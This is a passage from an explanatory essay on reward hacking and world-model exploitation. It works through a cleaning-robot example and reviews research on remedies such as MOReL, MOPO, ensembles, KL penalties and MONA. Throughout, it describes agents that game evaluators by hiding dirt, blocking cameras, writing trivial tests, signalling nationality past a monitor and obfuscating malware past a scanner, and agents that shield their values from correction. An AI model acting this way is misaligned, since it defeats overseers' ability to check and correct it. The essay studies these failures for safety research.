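That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. It is worth 1.5 to the owner and earns 0.5 under the simplified reward. Another policy never cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 60% of the time, so it scores 0.6 on both measures. The simplified reward ranks the second policy higher, even though it is worth less than half as much to the owner.

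Skalse and colleagues consider any set of policies that contains some policy and every small adjustment of its action probabilities. They prove that two rewards are hackable on such a set unless they rank all its policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves the same for world models.

Skalse's plain-language summary of the work, also called *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, includes a short proof for robots that can toss a coin at the start and remember the result. If no plan were best by both scores, the plan with the highest true score and the plan with the highest proxy score would already be a reversed pair. So suppose one plan is best by both scores and another is worst by both, and put each score on a scale from 0 to 10. Take any third plan whose two scores differ, such as one with a true score of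 7 and a proxy score of 4. A robot that tosses a weighted coin, and follows the best plan 55% of the time and the worst plan otherwise, gets 5.5 by both scores. The third plan has a higher true score than the coin toss but a lower proxy score, so the two are a reversed pair. A coin like this exists unless the two scores are equal for every plan.

The argument also works for world models, because the expected score of a coin toss is an average in the model as well as in reality. It doesn't cover policies that react only to the current state, since these can't remember a coin toss. The proof for these policies uses small changes to a policy. If some small change raises one score and lowers the other, it leads to a reversed pair. If no such change exists for any policy, the two scores always rise and fall together, and the policies have the same order under both.

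The theorem still applies even if the robot considers only policies close to the best, or only policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state.

The two failures differ when the set of policies is finite. For rewards, Skalse and colleagues show that a safe imperfect proxy always exists on a finite set, under a mild condition that the 2026 paper corrects. They add that this is unlikely to be of much practical use, because the safe proxy may be only a slightly altered copy of the true reward. World models have no such guarantee. In one example with three policies, the first earns a point at every step whatever happens, the second never earns anything and the third falls in between. Every possible world model ranks them correctly, so none is both safe and different in its ranking. The guarantee's failure is harmless in this example, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*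 leaves open when a safe model with a different ranking exists.

### Turning model exploitation into reward hacking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also proves that every case of model exploitation can be rewritten as a case of reward hacking. The method needs each policy's *visit counts*, which record how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. It works as follows:

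1. Find two policies that the world model ranks in the wrong order.
2. Work out the visit counts of both in the real world.
3. Subtract the counts of the policy that is really better from those of the policy that the model favours.
4. Use the differences as a new reward.

For the robot with the wrong map, cleaning the attic is the better plan, but its model gives a higher score to cleaning the bedroom and kitchen. In the real house, the attic plan vacuums the attic once, and the bedroom and kitchen plan pushes once against each of two locked doors. Ignoring discounting, the new reward gives 1 point for pushing against either door and subtracts 1 for vacuuming the attic. The door-pushing plan scores 2 and the attic plan scores −1. The lead of 3 is the sum of the squared differences between the plans, 1 + 1 + 1. This sum is positive, and so the method works, whenever the two plans differ in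 what they do.

A robot with a wrong map therefore makes the same choice between these two plans as a robot with a perfect map that earns points for pushing against locked doors. Someone who saw only that choice could not tell the robots apart. But the first robot stops pushing once it finds that the doors are locked, while the second continues because it still earns points.

The second reward is constructed after the fact rather than designed in advance, and constructing it requires knowing which plans the model got wrong. It need not match the model's ranking of any other plans. The theorem shows that the two failures can produce the same reversal, but it doesn't show that they have the same cause or can be fixed the same way.

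The rewriting does not work in the other direction. For example, suppose a robot has a green button and a red button and can follow only two policies, always pressing green or always pressing red. One reward gives a point for each green press, and the other gives a point for each red press. With a discount factor of 0.9, always pressing green is worth 10 under the first reward and 0 under the second, and the values are reversed for always pressing red, so the two rewards are as hackable as a pair can be.

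No error in a world model could produce this reversal. The robot's score depends only on which button it presses, and its choice of button doesn't depend on where it is. A model that wrongly predicted that the green button floods the house would still predict 10 points for pressing it, as long as the reward stayed the same. The example works only if the policies are this simple. If the robot could also press green in the kitchen and red elsewhere, its score would depend on how often it was in the kitchen, and an inaccurate world model could get that frequency wrong.

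Some disagreements about what is worth doing don't correspond to any disagreement about facts. A designer therefore can't rely on the symmetry of the definitions to conclude that a better world model will fix evaluator exploitation, because every world model in this example is already good enough.

### What a ranking leaves out

The definition of hackability treats the true reward and the proxy symmetrically, which Skalse and colleagues call counter-intuitive. Training is unlikely to find a policy that the proxy underrates, so such a policy is much less worrying than one the proxy overrates. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change, which would delight people but leave the dishwashing reward unchanged.

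For the same reason, a hackable reward may never be hacked. A reversed pair shows that some improvement in the proxy would make things worse, but not whether a search would ever find it. The paper suggests weighting each reversal by how likely training is to encounter it, which would require assumptions about the search.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a later definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which treats one score as the standard and the other as a stand-in. Under this definition, a proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward to begin with, but the policy that scores best by the proxy does worse by the true reward than a chosen reference policy. If the robot's reference policy is to clean by the usual route, worth 7 to the owner, then an evaluator that gives its top score to hiding dirt under the rug, worth 1, is hackable.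 The definition still doesn't address whether the agent or the owner will find out.

A ranking also doesn't show which of the two scores the agent would follow if it had both. A robot with a wrong map aims to do well in the real house, so it would replace the map's ranking with the real one. A robot that aims for the inspector's points already follows the ranking that fits its goal. It might use the owner's ranking as information, for instance to guess where the inspector will look, but it has no reason to adopt it.

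Each definition also changes one thing at a time, while a real planner may have both faults at once. In terms of the three scores, exploitability compares P with A and hackability compares A with W. The planner chooses by P, and the owner cares about W. Suppose the robot wrongly believes that the rug is nailed to the floor:

| Plan | P | A | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean by the usual route | 7 | 7 | 7 |
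| Sweep the dirt under the rug | 2 | 8 | 1 |

Suppose a robot can either clean the floor or hide the dirt. Its world model swaps the outcomes of the two plans, and its evaluator wrongly scores hidden dirt above a clean floor. This pair of errors is a fault under both definitions, yet the errors cancel, so the robot cleans the floor and the owner is happy. If someone corrects only the world model, the robot hides the dirt, because the evaluator still scores that outcome higher.

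### One network in two roles

The term "reward model" also hides the distinction, because researchers use it for networks that do different things. Suppose a network uses a camera image to estimate how much dirt the robot will pick up in that spot. It mistakes the pattern on a rug for dirt and predicts 9 grams, when the rug holds 1.

In one design, the robot has a scale in its dustbin, earns a point per gram, and uses the network only to plan. Each time it vacuums the rug, the scale shows 1 gram and the learning algorithm corrects the network. If each correction halves the error, the network's estimate falls from 9 to 5, then to 3 and then to 2, and the robot soon goes elsewhere.

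Another design has no scale. The developers train the same network on people's judgments of how much dirt the robot has removed, and use its output as the reward. The robot receives 9 points for vacuuming the rug and another 9 for vacuuming it again, so it may spend all day on the same clean rug.

| Design | P | A | W | Whose error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network forecasts, the scale rewards | 9 | 1 | 1 | The planner's |
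| The network rewards | 9 | 9 | 1 | The evaluator's |

The network and its mistake are the same in both designs, but the designs differ in whether an outside score arrives after the robot acts. If people keep rating the robot's newest behaviour, as in Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the second network can improve too. The correction depends on these new ratings, however, and is limited to what the raters can see.

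Many agents contain both kinds of network. An agent trained on a reward predictor may also learn a value function, which forecasts the predictor's future output. As the value function improves, it also forecasts the predictor's mistakes more accurately. This reduces the planner's own error without reducing the reward predictor's.

In the essay *Foom & Doom 2*, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes explains that a planning agent usually judges plans with a learned value function, which he also calls a learned reward model. After the agent carries out a plan, the real reward corrects the value function. Byrnes therefore thinks that errors in the value function matter less than many researchers assume, as long as the agent keeps learning.

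Byrnes makes two exceptions. Some acts are irreversible, such as editing the reward function or building another AI, so a later correction comes too late. An agent may also deliberately avoid an experience that would change its values, as people avoid a drug because they don't want to become addicted. The value function then never receives the reward that would have altered it.

The essay's example of the second role is a language model trained on human preferences. Such training normally keeps the model close to its original behaviour. If developers optimise harder, the model finds answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly. In an imagined dialogue, a sceptic replies that this is harmless, because the model just repeats the word "bean". Byrnes answers that today's language models owe most of their ability to imitating human text, so heavy optimisation makes them worse at everything.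 He predicts that an agent that got its abilities from reinforcement learning would instead pursue the flawed reward competently. No such AI exists yet, but the prediction does give people a reason to be less reassured by nonsensical exploits.

### A checker that borrows the planner's map

A safety checker is supposed to catch the planner's mistakes, but if it uses the planner's world model to predict a plan's result, one factual error in that model can make both their predictions wrong.

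Suppose the fast route through the house crosses some old floorboards. That route is worth 9 points if the boards hold and 2 if they break, and a slow route around them is worth 6. The boards are rotten, but the map shows them as sound, so the robot predicts 9 for the fast route. The checker uses the same map, so it also scores the route at 9 and approves it. The boards break when the robot crosses them, and the route earns 2 points.

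As with the shortcut through the locked door, the 7-point error belongs to the evaluator if the robot aims for the checker's score, and to the planner if it aims for the result. Both descriptions refer to the same mistake in the same map, so adding them to get 14 would count it twice. Correcting that mistake removes the error under either description.

The comparison with model exploitation works best in this case. The checker applies the right standard to a factual error, and the planner relies on the same error. But even here, whether the robot has a reason to check the fact depends on its goal. Suppose it assigns a 30% chance to the boards being rotten. Inspecting them takes no time or effort, and the result goes into the map. The checker uses only the map's best guess, which is currently "sound".

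| What the robot works for | Cross without looking | Look first |
|---|---|---|
| The checker's score | 9 | 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.1 |
| The actual result | 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.9 | 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.1 |

A robot that is trying to achieve the actual result inspects the boards before acting. One that is trying to maximize the checker's score does better if it skips the inspection, because an honest inspection might lose it the checker's approval. Errors in a planner's world model normally lower its score, but they can raise it when the evaluator uses the same model.

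Giving the checker its own map helps if the two maps have different errors. Suppose each map omits 5% of the hazards in a house. A checker that uses the planner's map misses every hazard the planner misses, or 50 out of 1,000. If the maps' errors were independent, only about 2 or 3 hazards out of 1,000 would be missing from both. But real maps are seldom independent, and two maps built from the same camera footage will probably omit the same hazards.

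Giving the checker a separate map also has a drawback, because the planner's map may contain facts that the checker needs. If the planner's map correctly shows dirt under the rug, a checker that reads it can reject a plan that an inspector with a camera would approve. Hibbard's proposal in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, to score predicted states of the world instead of observations, relies on this advantage. Sharing the planner's map helps when the map is right and the planner's aim is wrong, but it doesn't protect against errors in the map.

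### Byrnes's threat model

The comparison also shapes arguments about the long-term risks of AI. For example, Byrnes's 2021 essay *My AGI Threat Model* describes in detail how people might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that could learn almost any intellectual task, and how that could end in catastrophe.

Byrnes assumes that the AGI will be a model-based reinforcement learning agent, partly because researchers already build such systems, including MuZero, and partly because Byrnes thinks the human brain works in a similar way. The agent has three learned parts: a world model, a value function and a planner. Programmers write a fourth part, the reward calculator. The planner proposes a plan, the world model predicts its results and the value function evaluates them. After the agent acts, the calculator issues a reward, which the learning algorithm uses to adjust the value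 function. All three learned parts keep changing after the agent is deployed.

The reward may differ from what the designers want, which Byrnes calls the *outer alignment problem*, and the value function may differ from the reward, which is the *inner alignment problem*. The first mismatch is plainly the evaluator's error. The second looks like the planner's, because the value function is a learned estimate and the planner searches for plans that score highly on it, just as it does with an imperfect world model.

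Demski challenged part of this in the comments on *My AGI Threat Model*, arguing that the value function shouldn't equal the reward because it is meant to predict total future reward. Byrnes agreed and accepted that the essay had conflated two learned parts, one that predicts the reward calculator's output and one that predicts total future reward.

Demski wrote that "Learning the reward function is asking for trouble." Unlike an observation-utility agent, an agent that plans by predicting its reward has a reason to take over the system that calculates it. Demski would therefore prefer to give the planner direct access to the reward function, but admits that writing one by hand is also asking for trouble.

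Byrnes replied that the agent in the essay is already close to an observation-utility agent. It chooses between plans with its present value function, which serves as a utility function, and the reward calculator occasionally edits that function from outside. Such an agent might come to want reward for its own sake, as some people are hedonists, but it doesn't have to. Demski found this reasonable but called the situation "a big mess", because it is hard to see what evidence the agent could use to learn that reward itself is not the goal.

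The exchange shows that the inner gap can mean two things. If the value function is the agent's forecast of a reward it wants, a difference between the forecast and the reward is a mistake by the agent's own standards, and the agent would welcome a correction. If the value function instead defines what the agent wants, the difference is not a mistake by those standards, and a correction would change the agent's aims.

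On the second reading, the signs that normally occur together in model exploitation no longer do. The reward still differs from what the value function predicted, so the learning algorithm still makes its adjustment, but the part of the system that plans does not want that adjustment. Byrnes's *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* relates model-based learning to the more familiar idea of an agent with desires. On this account, the whole system can be a reward maximizer while the planning part pursues desires of its own.

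### Which steps survive

The argument for the outer gap is that programmers must turn what they want into code, human feedback is expensive, and people can't always judge whether an action was right. None of these reasons depends on a likeness to errors in a world model, so the argument holds unchanged.

Byrnes's first reason for the inner gap is that different value functions can fit the same rewards. An agent that loses points for lying might learn to avoid lying, or only to avoid being caught. But if it loses points only when it is caught, the second rule predicts the reward perfectly. This example therefore belongs with the outer gap, because the agent's forecast is right and the evaluator is wrong, as with the robot that learns to make floors look clean. More experience would only confirm the rule, which strengthens Byrnes's conclusion.

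The second reason is that the learning algorithm may credit the wrong cause. Byrnes compares this to a story about the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt butterflies on a date, took them for love and later learned she had the flu. The comparison with model exploitation holds up well here, because an agent that wrongly values something gets less reward than it predicted, and further experience tends to correct the error. This reason is therefore weaker than it first appears, except for the irreversible acts and avoided experiences that Byrnes later singled out.

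The comparison is stronger if learning stops. Demski doubted that agents would need to keep updating their value functions after training, and noted that most development at the time involved training a system first and using it afterwards. Once the value function stops changing, the network still evaluates every plan, but later rewards no longer correct its errors. This puts it in much the same position as a fixed evaluator.

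Another step in the argument is that the agent may protect its current values from correction. People do this when they leave their phone across the room so that it can't distract them later from today's goal. A planner that works for real results has no reason to protect errors in its world model, so those errors offer no parallel. The step needs a separate premise, that the agent understands how its training works and cares more about its current values than about future reward. That premise is plausible for some agents, but evidence that planners exploit their world models does not support it.

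Byrnes also worries about what happens when the agent's understanding of the world changes. Suppose an AGI aims to do what its programmer wants, and believes the programmer has a single consistent set of goals. If it later learns that the programmer has conflicting wishes that vary with the situation, its beliefs become more accurate, but its aim no longer refers to anything definite. In Byrnes's more extreme example, an AGI that has been helpful for seven years reads a philosophy book and stops valuing human lives above those of ants.

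In Byrnes's agent, the value function takes its input from the concepts in the world model, so a change to the world model can alter what the agent values. The formal comparison can't represent this, because exploitability assumes that the reward stays the same while the world model changes. Such changes are still a concern, because learning more about the world could widen the gap between what the agent pursues and what people want.

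The last steps of the argument are that many groups will be able to train such agents, that no one will have an easy way to test whether a safety method works, and that misaligned AGIs could do lasting harm even if other groups built safe ones. These are claims about technology and society, so whether they are true doesn't depend on the comparison.

In the exchange, Demski proposed judging a value function by whether its predictions are ever catastrophically wrong, rather than by their average accuracy. This idea applies to both failures, because good average accuracy gives little protection against a wide search, whether the errors come from false beliefs or a flawed reward.

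Byrnes doubts that dividing the problem into an outer and an inner part helps much in solving it. The reward will differ from what people want, the value function will differ from the reward, and the agent's behaviour depends on both. The approaches Byrnes finds most promising, such as reading an agent's concepts directly from its network, would connect what people want to the value function without treating the two gaps separately.

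## Which remedies work for which failure

Developers have tried to prevent bad plans with more data, more caution, narrower searches and shorter horizons. Some of these remedies were first developed to correct a planner's own errors and do little when the evaluator is wrong.

### More experience

Another month in the house would correct the cleaning robot's map and so reduce P − A, but would leave A − W unchanged. If the robot swept dirt under the rug 20 times that month, it would record 20 scores of 8 for work worth 1. A reward predictor trained on those records would learn to give hidden dirt a high score.

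If the owner lifts the rug and relabels the records, changing the 20 scores from 8 to 1, the robot can learn from the month it has already worked, because the record of its actions was accurate all along. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) reused data this way in *MOPO*, taking recordings of a simulated cheetah learning to run and recalculating the rewards to favour jumping. An agent that learned only from these recordings scored 4,017, while the best recorded run scored 1,809. However, they could calculate the new rewards with a formula, whereas someone has to look for hidden dirt.

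*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "patching" for the usual response to reward hacking, in which developers notice bad behaviour and change the reward so that it no longer encourages that behaviour. Patching fails when nobody can detect the behaviour, and it can make detection harder. In the paper's example, an agent that learns to earn money starts emailing people malicious software, and a scanner catches it. If the developers then penalise the agent for each alarm, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it.

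### Caution where world models disagree

A planner that can't collect new data can still avoid plans it knows too little about. To identify these plans, developers train an *ensemble*, a group of world models that learn from the same recordings but start from different random settings. The models tend to agree where there is plenty of data and disagree elsewhere. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this disagreement to a lack of data and distinguishes it from randomness in the world itself.

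Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use disagreement to fence off part of the world:

1. They train four world models on the recordings.
2. For each state and action, they measure the largest distance between any two of the four predictions. If it exceeds a threshold, they mark that state and action as unknown.
3. They add an imaginary state called HALT. A rollout that takes an unknown action goes there and collects a penalty at every further step.
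4. They plan in this altered model.

They prove that no policy can look much better in the altered model than it really is. If the planner knows how the task starts, the predicted value exceeds the real one by at most

2γ × R × H² × α

where R is the largest reward, H is the effective horizon and α is the largest error the model can make about a known action. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and an α of 0.001, the limit is 0.18 points out of a possible 10. It grows with the square of the horizon, much like the error behind the safe-horizon theorem. It also works in one direction only. The planner avoids large disappointments, but it may underrate a good plan that passes through unknown territory.

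Kidambi and colleagues tested the method on 20 combinations of recordings and simulated robots that hop, walk or run. It had the best score in 12, compared with 5 for the best earlier method. A planner that used the learned model without the safeguard did surprisingly well at first, but on three of the four robots its real performance could collapse after a few hundred rounds of improvement. With the safeguard, the predicted return never rose far above the real one.

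MOPO, Yu and colleagues' method, penalises uncertainty instead of keeping the planner out of unfamiliar areas. It subtracts λu from each reward, where u estimates the model's error and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If an unfamiliar corridor saves the robot 3 points and the penalty is 1, the robot takes it, while the MOReL planner would stay out. The real return is at least as high as the penalised prediction, provided that u never underestimates the error. In practice, Yu and colleagues set u to the largest standard deviation that any model in the ensemble predicted, which isn't guaranteed to meet that condition. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses a similar penalty to train policies for real robots.

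Caution can lower performance, sometimes by a lot. One of MOPO's tests used recordings of a simulated hopping robot, half of them from an expert policy, with scores scaled so that an expert gets 100. Simply imitating the recordings scored 112. MOPO scored 24 with its uncertainty penalty and 56 without it, although the 56 varied widely between runs. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also observes that MOPO often fails to match expert performance present in its data. MOReL scored 109 on the same recordings, but its performance also depends on what the recordings cover. On a four-legged robot, its total reward was 3,663 with data from a partly trained policy and only 1,001 with data from random movements.

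Neither method reduces A − W. As *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes, both take the reward function as known. The cleaning robot has many recordings of dirt going under the rug, so its world models agree about the result and the penalty is zero. Caution can even make the robot prefer a familiar exploit to unfamiliar honest work. If a new cleaning method would earn 9 points but carries a penalty of 3, it scores 6, so the robot will keep sweeping dirt under the rug for 8.

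### Ensembles of evaluators

Reward models also disagree where they lack data, so developers have built ensembles of them. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) combined the scores of several reward models, both to train language models and to choose among finished answers. Optimising against a single reward model could raise its score without raising the score of another reward model trained on the same data. Ensembles reduced this problem, and they worked better when their members had differed since pretraining, the first stage of training on large amounts of text, than when they differed only in the later stage. But some reward hacking remained because all the members made similar mistakes.

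Suppose each predictor's error is the sum of two independent parts, one shared by all the predictors with a standard deviation of 1 and one of its own with a standard deviation of 2. A single predictor's error then has a standard deviation of √(1 + 4), or about 2.2. Averaging five predictors lowers this to about 1.3, and averaging 100 lowers it to 1.02, but adding more can't lower it below 1 because averaging doesn't reduce the shared part.

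A penalty for disagreement doesn't help with errors that all the predictors share either. If five predictors judge the same camera footage and all give hidden dirt 8 points, their average is 8 and their disagreement is zero. World models can also share a mistake, for example if every recording they were trained on comes from a day when the cellar door was open. In that case, though, the robot will discover the mistake when it finds the door closed.

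Ensembles therefore need members that fail differently, which costs money. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes cheaper designs in which the members share one large network but have separate final layers. However, sharing a network gives the members more ways to make the same mistakes.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, adds a second warning sign: disagreement among the people who rate the agent's behaviour. The agent keeps five estimates of each action's value and compares three annotators' ratings of its reward. It then divides the average value estimate by

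1 + λ × (α × σₘ + β × σₕ)

where σₘ is the standard deviation of the value estimates and σₕ that of the annotators' ratings. In the main experiments λ was 2 and both α and β were 0.5, so the divisor was simply 1 + σₘ + σₕ. An action with an estimated value of 8 and deviations of 1 and 2 gets a score of 2. A duller action with a value of 6 and deviations of 0.1 each gets 5, so the agent prefers it.

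Singha tested this in small grid worlds where the goal pays 10 points and a trap, which the designers want the agent to avoid, pays 4 points per visit. Removing parts of the method had these effects:

| Version of the agent | Average trap visits |
|---|---|
| Ignores uncertainty | 16.2 |
| Measures both kinds but does not discount | 13.5 |
| Discounts for annotators' disagreement only | 9 |
| Discounts for disagreement between value estimates only | 4 |
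| Discounts for both | 0 |

The annotators were programs, however, and Singha designed them to rate traps differently. One gave steady, accurate ratings, one rated the traps as moderately attractive, and one rated them erratically. If all three had rated the traps as equally attractive, σₕ would have been zero. Singha acknowledges that the method would preserve any bias that real annotators share.

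The agent's caution also kept it from doing its task well. On the largest grid, it visited traps 93.6% less often than a standard agent, but its average reward was only 1.23. Going straight to the goal would have earned about 8.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Another remedy limits how far a search can move from behaviour that has worked before. When developers train a language model on human feedback, they usually subtract a penalty from its reward. The penalty is proportional to its KL divergence from the original model, the measure of distance that Gao and colleagues used in their 2022 study.

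Penalizing a planner for departing from a trusted policy can reduce errors in both the world model's predictions and the reward predictor's scores. Familiar behaviour leads to situations the world model has data about and produces results like those the reward predictor learned from. But the penalty only preserves what the trusted policy already does, so if a cleaning robot's trusted policy sometimes hides dirt, the penalty won't correct that.

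Keeping the policy near the recorded behaviour also limits what the agent can achieve. On the jumping task, Yu and colleagues compared MOPO with three methods that do this. The best of those three scored 1,070, well below the best run in the recordings.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely if the evaluator's errors are heavy-tailed. A policy can leave almost all its answers unchanged and, very rarely, give one that the evaluator mistakenly scores enormously high.

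Suppose a policy gives an answer that scores above 10,000 once in every 1,000 answers. That adds at least 10 points to its average score. If p is the new probability of such answers and q the original one, the divergence is roughly p × ln(p/q), so the cost depends on how rare they were to begin with:

- With a heavy tail, the share of original answers that score above t might be 1/t². Then q is one in 100 million, and the divergence is about 0.01.
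- With a light tail, the share might be e⁻ᵗ. Then q is e⁻¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰, and the divergence is about 10.

In the heavy-tailed case, the policy gains its 10 points with almost no penalty, and the penalty is even smaller if it uses rarer answers with higher scores. True worth hardly improves, because 999 of every 1,000 answers are the same as before. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true worth, loosening the penalty raises true worth, and can raise it without limit if true worth is unbounded.

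Kwa and colleagues then examined two publicly available reward models, and most of the evidence suggested light tails. They also searched for text strings with extreme scores. Using the best string 1% of the time would have given a policy a divergence of about 13 and raised its average score by less than 0.03 points.

Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues think the errors are probably not independent of true worth. Their reassuring result assumes light-tailed, independent errors, so it may not apply to real reward models. They also prove that disastrous policies exist, but not that training will find them. Developers can rule out this particular failure by capping the reward.

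### Two reasons to plan less far ahead

Jiang and colleagues' argument for short horizons depends on the world model being inaccurate, so it weakens as data accumulates. Shorter plans reduce P − A, but they reduce A − W only if the exploit happens to take more steps than the planner considers.

Farquhar and colleagues shorten the horizon for a different reason. An agent with an excellent world model can use its early steps to rig the evaluation of its later ones. A cleaning robot might push the sofa in front of the inspection camera, which earns no immediate reward but lets it hide dirt later.

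Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), trains the agent to maximise the reward for its current step only. To stop this from producing short-sighted behaviour, an overseer looks ahead and rewards steps that seem useful for the rest of the task. The robot therefore gets credit for moving the sofa only if the overseer can see a good reason to move it. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the trick. Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both:

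- *Writing tests and code.* A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program, which earned points for passing those tests. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that almost any program could pass. It earned more reward than the MONA model, but its programs did worse on held-out tests.
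- *Reviewing loans.* A language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the answer that earned the reward, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more favourably for some nationalities, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality missed this. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model's did not, and it scored about as well as possible without using nationality.
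- *Blocking a camera.* In a grid world, an agent earned a point for pushing a block into a hole, and the episode ended when a camera saw the block go in. An agent that planned far ahead blocked the camera with one block and then pushed both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one block, as the designers wanted.

The researchers also varied the horizon and the quality of the overseer's foresight in the camera world. With poor foresight, an agent that optimised only one step often failed at the task. Longer horizons improved performance but eventually led to the exploit. Even with very noisy foresight, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without the exploit.

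MONA works only if the approval doesn't depend on what happens after the agent acts. One version of the loan task replaced the overseer's forecast with a trial run, in which a fixed copy of the model made the decision. The agent learned to signal the applicant's nationality to that copy through the tone of its summary. Real results are the best way to correct a planner's world model, but using them can also bring back the problem of fooling the evaluator. A developer who wants to prevent both failures would have to use results to improve the predictions but keep them out of the approval.

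MONA also rules out good plans that the overseer can't understand. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance would probably have given it a low rating.

Single-step exploits remain possible under MONA. In the programming task, for example, the model could still write a program that just stores the expected answers. The agent also still has an incentive to make its current step look better than it is. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. In 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, which they thought developers could still monitor and patch.

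### Approval of single actions

MONA develops an older idea, the *approval-directed agent*, which chooses each action by how much a person would approve of it. *Stable Pointers to Value II* presents this as a way around the hard problem of wireheading, the agent's incentive to manipulate the person it is supposed to satisfy. If plans are scored by that person's present judgment, a plan to manipulate the person gets a low score, just as a plan to rewrite an observation-utility agent's scorer gets a low score from the present scorer.

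*"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) compares this to human pride. Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex could win Hugh's praise by tricking him into thinking that Alex is honest. But Alex imagines that Hugh would be appalled by the plan, and that counts against it even if Alex is certain that Hugh would never find out.

The imagined Hugh is also the weak point. Nobody can judge the billions of plans an advanced AI might consider, so the agent needs a learned stand-in for its overseer. Developers can find out where the stand-in is wrong about the overseer by asking the real person, at least for plans that person can understand, but asking won't reveal the overseer's own mistakes that the stand-in has reproduced. One commenter on the post objects that imagined approval has no feedback loop to correct it when it drifts from what is actually good.

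The approach tolerates rough errors about obvious cases, since even a crude model of people implies that they would not approve of being killed. It works less well for unfamiliar ideas. An AI that designs new technology may consider plans in terms that no human has heard of, and a stand-in with the overseer's present knowledge can't rate those plans. Another commenter suggests rewarding the AI for explanations that the stand-in can follow. The post leaves both problems open.

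### Repairing a world model with human judgments

Human judgments can also correct the planner's forecasts. RENEW, which Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested in mazes, uses the formula that Christiano and colleagues used to train their reward predictor, but replaces a clip's total reward with the logarithm of the probability that the world model gives to the events in a rollout. When a judge marks one of two rollouts as more realistic, training makes its events more probable relative to those in the other. Most of the questions put to judges concern situations where the predictions of an ensemble of world models differ. RENEW is meant to make planning in those situations safe, whereas MOReL would keep the planner out of them.

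Choosing the questions this way helped. In 20-by-20 mazes, 1,600 labels raised accuracy from 87.9% to 94.9%, compared with 93.2% when the questions were spread evenly. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, evenly spread questions made the model worse, while RENEW improved it. But labels carry little information. A model trained from scratch on labels needed about a million of them to match one trained on 1,000 recorded moves. The researchers measured the models' accuracy, but not whether planners then chose better routes.

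Human judges, unlike the program that supplied these labels, will sometimes be wrong. Random errors do limited harm. If judges pick the realistic outcome 90% of the time, a model that fits their answers makes it nine times as probable as the alternative. But if a common misconception leads 90% of them to pick the false outcome, the same training makes the false outcome nine times as probable as the realistic one.

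If the judges wrongly believe that a door is locked, their mistake can last as long as a false wall in the mazes. Once all the models in the ensemble have learned the judges' belief, their predictions no longer differ, so RENEW might not query the door again.

The harm can be worse if the same people also score the results. Suppose the owner and the inspector both believe that a strong cleaning fluid is harmless to wooden floors. They mark rollouts with an undamaged floor as more realistic, so the robot's model learns to predict an undamaged floor. After the robot uses the fluid, the floor looks spotless and the inspector awards the 9 points that the robot expected. A month later the varnish peels off, showing that the plan was worth only 2 points. Before the training, the model might have predicted the damage, and someone who checked its forecast could have stopped the plan.
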